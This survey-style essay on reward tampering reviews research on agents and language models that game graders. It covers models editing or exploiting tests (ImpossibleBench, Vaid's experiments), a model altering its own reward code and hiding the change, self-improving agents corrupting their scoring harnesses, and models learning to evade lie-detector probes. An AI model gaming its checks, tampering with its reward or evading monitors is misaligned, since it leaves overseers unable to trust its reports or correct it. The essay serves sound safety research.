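Hibbard distinguishes three situations by how much the designer knows about the environment. In chess, the designer knows the environment completely and can write both the model and the utility function in advance. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible. The physical world falls in between, because the designer knows, for example, that it contains people but not how the agent's model will represent them. For this case, Hibbard suggests writing a specification, such as a description and photographs of a particular person, and having an algorithm search the learned model for something that matches. He assumes that such an algorithm exists and doesn't discuss how it would work.

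In his example, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", which matches only r. If the model had two unobserved variables, the specification would be ambiguous. If it had none, the agent would have nothing to maximize and could only fail or keep exploring.

A neural network has no named variables, and people may be unable to interpret its internal state. That state may also represent both real diamonds and fakes, and the reward function has to pick out the real ones. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows formally that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the inner state of the world. To write such a utility function, the designer must already be able to distinguish the world's inner state from the agent's delusion. The designer of a current-reward-function agent must similarly decide which parts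 of the world make up the reward parameter, but can at least inspect the files and programs involved.

If the reward function misreads some internal states, the agent may be able to earn reward by entering those states. Everitt and Hutter therefore claim only that belief-based rewards solve input tampering if the reward function can correctly infer from the agent's beliefs whether the task is done.

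### When the agent's representation changes

A reward function that reads the agent's model correctly today may misread it after more training. Suppose the goal area either contains a diamond or doesn't, and the agent is 90% sure that it does. One model might represent this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that returns the first number works with the first model. If training turns the first model into the second, the same function rewards the agent for believing that the goal area is empty.

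A TI-considering agent that foresees this has a reason to keep its model unchanged or to make sure the reward function changes with the model. A TI-ignoring agent has no such reason if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. It allows the update, and its reward function may then misread its beliefs. Everitt and Hutter suggest continually training the reward function on the agent's internal states so that it changes with the representation, but this again makes feedback tampering possible.

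A larger change can remove the things the reward function refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, which may not mention atoms, its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

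De Blanc's solution is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one. If U is a utility function on old states, and φ assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states, then the agent can score new states with U ∘ φ, which means translating first and then applying U. To find φ, he also looks for a translation from old states to new ones. He chooses the two translations together so that, starting from either model, translating a state into the other model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as the original model. The two models should also predict the same observations.

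He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five. The best translation from 10 runs of a simple search was:

| New location | Translation into the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | Location 1 |
| 2 | Location 2 |
| 3 | Location 2 or 3, with probability about one half each |
| 4 | Location 3 |
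| 5 (right end) | Location 4 (right end) |

The agent should therefore go to the new right end, which is the desired result. This case is easy because the agent can see when it is at an end of the corridor. If its goal had been to stand at the old location 2, the translation would give a utility of 1 to the new location 2 and about 0.5 to the new location 3. It is unclear whether the designer would agree, since the original goal doesn't settle it. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large models.

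### Telling real results from faked measurements

Whether anyone can build a reward function that reads a model's beliefs is partly an empirical question. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested a simplified version of this question in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They took language models that could predict measurement results and tried to turn them into classifiers of whether the measurements were accurate.

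In one of Roger and colleagues' four datasets, each example is a short Python program in which a vault starts with a diamond inside. A protector and a robber act on the vault, and three measurements follow: how shiny its contents are, how hard they are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. All three can be positive after the robber has taken the diamond, for example if the vault holds an equally hard rock and other code has overwritten the other two checks. The researchers call this a fake positive.

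The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always matched the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. The untrusted programs included 40% real positives and 10% fake positives, with no labels to tell them apart. This split imitates the situation of a developer who understands simple behaviour well enough to rule out tampering but can't follow what a more capable system does.

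Training a model to predict whether all the measurements will be positive doesn't teach it to tell real positives from fake ones, because the answer is yes in both cases. Roger and colleagues therefore trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input. One of their more successful probes learned to recognize programs whose measurements disagreed, since disagreement suggests that somebody tampered with only some of the measurements. They then used this probe on programs whose measurements were all positive.

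They scored detection by the probability that a randomly chosen real positive ranks above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing gives 0.5. They used the same kind of score for how well the models predicted individual measurements:

| Dataset | Predicting individual measurements | Detecting fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.97 | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | 0.92 | Probes beat the baselines but were far from perfect |
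| Conditions on how to edit a text | 0.84 | The best probe clearly beat the baselines but fell short of the ceiling |
| Whether a program is correct | 0.77 | The baselines beat the new techniques |

The ceiling is the performance of a probe trained on the true labels. For the diamond dataset, Roger and colleagues write in their discussion that none of the techniques comes close to this ceiling, but in their summary table they report that four do.

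The probes did worst on the dataset that most resembles a problem developers already have, where a program passes its tests without being correct. This may be weak evidence about the probes, because the model was also poor at predicting the test results and so may not have had the knowledge that a probe was supposed to find. In all four datasets, the tampering came from hand-written templates or from other language models following instructions. No model had learned to tamper during training, so the experiments don't show how well probes would detect tampering learned that way.

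### Using probes in training

*Features as Rewards* (2026) comes close to Hibbard's proposal. It trains a student model to make factually correct claims, using probes on a language model's internal features as the reward function. The probes are deliberately very simple, which limits what they can learn from the labelled data. But they judge claims in text, and a model that can recognize false claims may not be able to recognize tampering such as a covered camera.

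In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a probe influences the reward less directly. They trained a probe to detect lies from a language model's middle-layer activations, then used it to check pairs of answers, one truthful and one deceptive. A simulated expensive judge scored the answers that the probe flagged, and a simulated cheap judge scored the rest. The procedure ranked the lie above the truthful answer about 73% of the time when the probe missed the lie, and 12% of the time when the probe caught it. They then trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to train the language model.

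With the probe set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of the answers from a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% from one with 405 billion. The trend is encouraging, but 14% is still well above the 1% maximum expected if the trained model had lied in the same ways as the examples. Training may have favoured lies that the probe misses, or the probe may work less well on text that the model writes itself.

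The probe also needed training data similar to the data it was used on. When the two came from different sources, it could flag so many truthful answers that the method became impractical. A reward function that reads an agent's beliefs would face the same problem, because designers would need it most in situations they don't understand and therefore can't label.

Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the probe out of the reward itself. They cite other researchers' findings that a model trained directly against such a probe can learn to evade it, although a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model prevents this. Hibbard's argument doesn't cover this danger, because his agent scores plans with a model that choosing among them doesn't alter, whereas reinforcement learning on a neural network changes the network's internal states. If the reward comes from a probe on those states,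 training can produce states that the probe classifies as "the diamond is there" when it isn't.

A designer can avoid this by having the probe read a frozen copy of the original network, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did. When they instead retrained the probe on the trained model's activations, the measured rate of undetected lies changed no more than it did between random seeds. But their training kept the model close to the original. An agent that learns much more than its frozen copy may take actions whose results the copy can't predict, and a probe can't find knowledge that the copy doesn't have.

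## Whether real training setups can supply the access

In 2019, Everitt and Hutter wrote that query access "should be feasible" in many applications of reinforcement learning, because the reward function is usually a computer program. They also note that real problems, unlike games, don't come with a well-specified reward function, and that it is often hard to write a program that encourages the right behaviour. If the designer has a reward program, the agent can usually run it, but for many tasks no such program exists and the reward has to come from another source.

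### Where the reward comes from

| Source of the reward | Can it score an imagined state? | Cost of one answer | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program over simulator states | Yes | One run of the program | Faults in the program |
| Cost function in robotics | Yes | A short calculation | Wrong predictions of the robot's movements |
| Learned reward model | Yes, in the right input format | One run of a neural network | Unfamiliar states |
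| A person's judgement | Yes, from a description or simulation | Seconds to hours of work | Misjudgement and misleading descriptions |
| Outcome measured after a delay | Only if the agent can simulate the outcome | A long simulation | Wrong forecasts |

In a game or simulator, the reward program reads the simulator's own variables. An agent that plans with a copy of the simulator can pass those variables to the program and get exactly the reward the state would earn. If the agent has learned its own model of the game, it may represent states as long lists of numbers that the program can't read, so the designer has to translate them or train a reward function on them. Access matters least in simulators, though, because most of them keep the reward program out of the agent's reach, apart from leaks such as the Super Mario bug.

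Robots that plan their movements often have query access already. Their designers write a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed, such as

cost = (distance from gripper to cup)² + 0.1 × (motor force)².

The robot learns how its arm responds to commands, simulates many movements and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward. Designers usually give the robot its reward function to speed up learning. Everitt and Hutter, citing 2018 work by Chua and colleagues, point out that an agent that knows its reward function only has to learn how the world responds to its actions. The robot calculates the reward exactly, but from a predicted distance. If that prediction is off by 3 cm, the robot may score a plan as a perfect grasp when the gripper would close beside the cup. The robot may also be able to fool the camera or other sensor that locates the cup, and few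 tasks can be reduced to distances and forces.

When nobody can write the reward function as a formula, a learned reward model can score imagined states with little compute. This makes access easy to supply, but only to an approximation of the reward function, and a planner searching for high scores will tend to find the approximation's mistakes.

A person can judge an imagined state from a description or a simulated video. But a planner may need two thousand of these judgments for one decision, which would take almost 17 hours at 30 seconds each.

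The wording of the agent's question to the user also matters. Suppose the agent imagines a future in which it has talked the user into liking rocks. If it asks the user today whether they want this to happen, the answer reflects the user's present wishes, as holding the reward parameter fixed requires. If it instead asks whether the user would be happy in that future, an honest user would have to say yes.

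Some rewards depend on an outcome measured much later, such as whether a student passes an exam six months after using a tutoring program. The reward function returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and an agent can query it about any imagined exam result. Predicting the actual result is difficult because the agent has to simulate six months of the student's life. The designer could instead train a model to predict exam results directly from a tutoring session. Each query would then take little compute, but the model would be a reward predictor. If its training records included sessions in which the tutor leaked the exam questions, it would learn that leaking them leads to high reward.

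The 2019 claim therefore holds for simulators and for robots with simple physical goals. The reinforcement learning successes that Everitt and Hutter list at the start of their paper, including Go, chess and StarCraft, all come from games. When rewards depend on human judgements or delayed outcomes, an agent can usually query only a stand-in for the reward function, and the quality of that stand-in matters more than the agent's ability to query it.

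### How graders train language models

Developers train language models with reinforcement learning on tasks where a grader can score the model's output. The grader may be a set of tests, a program that compares the answer with a known solution, or another model. Training doesn't use the grader to score text that the model is only considering, although this access looks easy to supply because all of these graders can run on any text.

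*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) sets out the standard procedure. The state is the question together with the part of the answer written so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training looks for the parameters θ that maximize the average of

R(x, y),

where x is a question from the training set and y is a complete response that the model writes to it. The grader computes R(x, y) only when the response is finished. In the paper's own task, which is to find a path through a graph, the model has to put its final answer in a marked box. The reward function extracts the contents of the box and compares them with the correct path.

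The training software then updates the model. In a common method called group relative policy optimization, the model answers the same question several times, and the software compares each reward with the group's average. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the update makes the successful response more likely and the other three less likely. If all four earn 0, no reward differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

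The model learns whichever part of the reward it can already get, because only differences in reward matter. Suppose a response gets 0.1 for putting its answer in the box and 1 for being correct. If none of the four responses is correct but two use the box, the update favours those two. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons about this kind of training, describes how the format score climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays close to zero.

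The grader runs after the model has responded, and its result affects the model only by changing the model's parameters. The model never submits several imagined responses to the grader to pick the one with the best score.

### Why handing over the grader is not enough

A developer could easily show the model the grader's code or let the model run it. Many coding agents can already do something similar by running tests on a draft before they submit it. This is a form of query access, but it doesn't make them current-reward-function agents.

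Suppose the grader is a file of ten tests, and the model can edit the file. An honest response passes seven of the tests. Another response changes the file so that all ten pass, although its code would pass only two of the original tests. The training software runs the file as each response leaves it, so it gives the honest response a reward of 0.7 and the other a reward of 1. The update then makes tampering more likely, even if the model knew that its code would score 0.2 on the original tests, because the update doesn't use that knowledge.

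To change this, the developer has to change how the training software computes the reward. If the software runs an untouched copy of the tests, the tampering response earns 0.2 and the update makes it less likely. This is the same step as replacing Θ_t with Θ_k in a planner's sum, except that the training software does the scoring. The model doesn't need access to the grader, and nobody has to imagine a state, because the response already exists.

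An untouched copy gives weaker protection than current-reward-function planning. If a response altered the copy as well, it would receive a high reward and training would reinforce it, so the developer still has to guard the reward function. A current-reward-function planner has no reason to look for the copy. The copy also doesn't help when the tests are incomplete and a response passes them without doing the task.

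A developer could build something closer to a current-reward-function agent around a language model. The model would propose several solutions, a separate program would run each in its own isolated environment, and an untouched grader would score the results before the system submitted one of them. This is practical for small programs because running them takes little compute and has no lasting effects. For an agent that sends emails or manages a company's servers, the system would have to predict the results of each plan instead of running it, which requires a world model that language-model training doesn't ordinarily supply.

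### Whether trained policies pursue reward

The theory of reward tampering mostly concerns agents that maximize reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning need not produce such agents. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. In most cases, he doesn't expect training to produce one.

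His argument rests on what reward does during training. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the update is

θ ← θ + α R(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x).

Like the rating in decoupled approval, the reward only scales the update. It strengthens whatever led to the response, and the formula doesn't require the policy to represent the reward or aim for it.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. The resulting updates strengthen the robot's tendencies to recognize trash, pick it up and put it away. Later the robot may learn that the button causes these updates. But its training has reinforced decisions about trash rather than the button, so Turner sees no reason for it to press the button. Doing so would also train the robot to press buttons instead of putting trash away, which is a bad result by its present aims.

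This last step is how a TI-considering agent reasons. If Turner is right, a trained policy could decline to tamper without querying any reward function, because it would judge the change by the goals it had already learned. It would also share the TI-considering agent's main drawback. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that such an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse.

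Turner responds to the objection that training selects for high reward and should therefore select for agents that seek it. He argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that goes with reward during training. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce animals that aim at it.

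Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms eventually reach an optimal policy, but Turner points out that the theorems' conditions fail in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He accepts that an agent that hits the reward button early, while exploring, would learn to hit it again, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand the consequences. This exception covers the small experiments in which agents found a tampering action among their ordinary moves and kept using it.

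In 2023, Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, so it doesn't cover planners that explicitly search for the highest score. He agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximizer, would take control of its reward. He also says that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, because reward is common to all of them. He says he hadn't analyzed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. Developers now train language models under both conditions, and the pretraining data already includes a lot of text about tests, graders and rewards.

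Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, put Turner's view alongside two others: that powerful AIs will pursue reward for its own sake, and that they may end up with almost any long-term goal. All three kinds of AI can behave in ways that earn high reward in training, so high reward doesn't show which kind a developer has produced. The version published by Redwood Research defines a reward-seeking motivation as one that favours actions the AI believes will lead to high reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends, but that the same is true of several similar goals.

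### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To tell a model that pursues the grader's approval from one that pursues the task, researchers need a case in which the two conflict. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, create such cases by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, about a fictional world. In this world, the grader rewards one behaviour, while another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
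2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

The documents describe only what each authority wants, not how AI models respond, so the model can't copy behaviour from them. Højmark and colleagues kept the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model might not believe them or might realize it was being tested. They also had to include a second authority because, in early trials with only one, models often assumed that the others agreed with it. For example, a model that learned that the grader liked a certain style of code might adopt it because it thought users would like it too.

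Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be how often the model shows feature f when it believes that the grader G wants f and the other authority D doesn't. The measure is

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f),

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithmic scale makes it possible to compare features that are common with features that are rare.

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each trained to please a known authority. On short Python tasks, it identified the right authority every time. They then applied it to intermediate checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, with no safety training. As training progressed, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences in coding style. The results changed comparatively little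 during training when the documents set two other authorities against each other.

In another test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest, but it could complete the task only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | If it believed the grader rewards completing the task | If it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
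| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before it had seen any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise at close to this 87% rate. So it was already behaving much as if the grader rewarded completing the task, and it mostly stopped once it believed otherwise. Training a model to exploit its tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

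The evidence comes from coding tasks and from checkpoints that developers wouldn't release as they were. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some difference between the documents favoured one authority. Their measure doesn't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Turner claims that reward won't be what a trained agent intrinsically and primarily values, though he expects weaker values related to reward. The results therefore don't refute his narrow claim, but they are evidence against the view that ordinary training is unlikely to produce reward-seeking.

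Other evidence supports this. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adapted its output. A monitor of the model's internal activations also found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

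More information about the reward function helps a current-reward-function agent plan more accurately without adding any motive to tamper. But a model that seeks the grader's approval can use the same information to learn what the grader will accept, so giving it query access could make its behaviour worse.

### Visible and hidden tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often language models exploit tests they can see. They changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written specification. For example, a test requires the answer 3 when the specification implies 2. They instructed the models to follow the specification and to stop and report a faulty test. An honest model should pass none of the altered tasks, so every pass counts as cheating.

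The researchers made one version of the benchmark by changing a single expected answer, and the other by adding a test that contradicts an existing one, so that no consistent program can pass both tests. For the tasks drawn from large software projects, they ran the original correct solution and an empty solution, and removed any task that either one passed.

GPT-5, the most capable model tested, cheated on 76% of the software-project tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of short, single-file problems with one changed answer. More capable models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

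Zhong and colleagues then varied the models' access to the tests. With full access, the models could read and edit the tests. With read-only access, they could read them, and the researchers restored the originals before scoring in case the models had changed them. With no access, they couldn't see the tests. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the ordinary, unaltered tasks. Read-only access restored their performance on those tasks and stopped cheating by editing the tests, though other ways of cheating remained. It helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests.

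Restoring the originals is the untouched-copy method. As expected, it prevents a model from gaining reward by changing the grader, but not from fitting its answer to a grader it can read. The near-zero rate with hidden tests is partly a result of the design, because a model is unlikely to pass a test that contradicts the specification if it can't see the test. The rate is therefore little evidence of whether the model would exploit the tests if it could see them.

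Besides access, how often models cheat depends on their instructions, the feedback they get and whether they can ask for help. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones, while o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strict ones. Letting models submit several attempts and see which tests failed raised the average pass rate on unaltered software tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on those with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. When models could stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. This option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

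Impossible tasks measure cheating cleanly, but developers don't set such tasks on purpose. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that an agent can solve honestly. The agent sees a specification and tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests check whether the features work together as they would in real use. If an agent passes 100% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones, its reward hacking score is the 30-point gap. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but gaps remained, and they were larger for smaller models.

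Some of this gap may be a lack of skill, since combining features is harder than building them one at a time, and smaller models are probably worse at it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking. It uses a monitor to examine the solutions and counts confirmed cheats as a share of those that pass the visible tests. If it counted them as a share of all solutions, a model that failed every test would have a cheating rate of zero.

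*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) places shortcuts in an environment and uses a program to detect whether an agent takes them, so no judgement is needed. *BAITBENCH* (2026) also plants optional shortcuts, in machine-learning tasks, but relies on two language models as judges, which agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs. In runs the judges classed as reward hacking, agents had more often kept whichever version scored best on the visible measure. When a hacking run and an honest run are picked at random from the same conditions, the hacking run has more of these decisions about 76% of the time. This is only an association, and the judges could see the decisions when they classified the runs.

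A cleaner way to study the effect of training is to keep one evaluator out of it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which four open models train for 500 steps on 1,461 difficult programming problems, with rewards that depend on a flawed evaluator. A stricter evaluator checks the same solutions but does not influence training. Comparing the two pass rates shows how much of the improvement is real, provided the stricter evaluator has no flaws that the models also learn to exploit.

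### Telling a model what the grader accepts

A model can also learn about its grader without reading the tests. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. Working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. When Vaid added a sentence to the instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated, even though the rule was still in place.

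Examples of work the grader had accepted had an even larger effect. In one experiment, agents could look at a record of their teammates' work. When the record included a single cheat marked as accepted, the share of agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. A note that an audit had later reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record.

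Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, which fits the effect of changing only its label. The cheat also gives them working code that passes a test no correct solution can pass, which would explain why many agents copied rejected cheats too. Query access could have both effects, because an agent that can try answers on the grader learns what the grader accepts and has a working example as soon as one passes.

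The effect isn't universal, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, so it evidently understood the situation. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, and suggests that which model cheats more may depend on the setting. How a model uses information about its grader seems to depend heavily on how its developer trained it, though Vaid tested only one model from Anthropic.

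### From exploiting graders to changing them

Most of this evidence concerns reward gaming or the editing of test files in short tasks. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) is an early study of whether language models would alter their own reward code. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious dishonesty, from echoing a user's political views to falsifying a checklist. They then gave it a task it had not been trained on, in which it had access to a copy of its own training code, including the code that computed its reward.

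The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in 7 of them it also tried to hide the change. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never changed its reward in 100,000 trials. Retraining the model not to flatter users greatly reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it. The setting was artificial, because the researchers had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training and given it a hidden space to plan in. Anthropic did not claim that the models then in use would tamper in realistic situations.

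Agents have also shown interest in their graders outside such experiments. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents behind an unauthorized attack during an evaluation seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Self-improving agents have more opportunities to tamper, because their job is to change the code around the model. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, from September 2026, examines how often such changes corrupt the process that runs, scores, selects or records new versions. For example, an edit might replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score. The audit classifies each case by the part of the process it affects and by which of seven requirements it breaks, such as valid measurement or complete records.

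Nobody had labelled real changes as honest or tampered, so the researchers first built a test for auditors. They took recorded changes from three self-improving systems and had a language model insert pairs of edits. The edits in each pair were in the same place and appeared to serve the same purpose, but only one broke a requirement. Claude Opus 5 was the best auditor when asked to judge specific edits, with 90.4% accuracy. For the main study, the researchers chose GPT-5.6 Luna, which was much cheaper. When Luna had to find the tampering itself, it caught 74.9% of the tampered edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

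They then ran this auditor on published records from four self-improving systems and from ScientistOne, a research system that changes its workspace but not its own harness:

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

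These rates are based on an auditor's findings, which are not confirmed cases. If an iteration contains ten harmless edits and the auditor wrongly flags each with a probability of 6.3%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or about 48%. The real chance may be lower, since the researchers wrote the harmless edits in their test to resemble tampering. The auditor can also miss real cases, which lowers the reported rates. The researchers also inspected a sample of the auditor's output by hand.

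The definition is also broad enough to include careless programming, because it doesn't require that the agent intended to deceive or that the change improved its score. Many findings don't concern scoring. In HyperAgents, 59% of the 425 findings affected evaluation, but in ADAS the largest group, at 42%, affected how the system runs new versions.

How long the flagged changes lasted is more worrying than how often the auditor flagged them. In HyperAgents and DGM, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. The best agents at the end carried an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM. DGM, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is named after Schmidhuber's design, which needs a proof before it accepts a change. DGM instead keeps versions that do well in tests, so a change that corrupts the scores can help the version that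 contains it survive.

A developer could apply the idea behind current-reward-function planning here by scoring each new version with the evaluation code from before the change, stored where the agent can't edit it. Editing the evaluation code then wouldn't raise the new version's score. The developer would still have to protect the records and the rule for choosing which version to keep, because an agent that can rewrite those can get its preferred version kept without changing the evaluation code.
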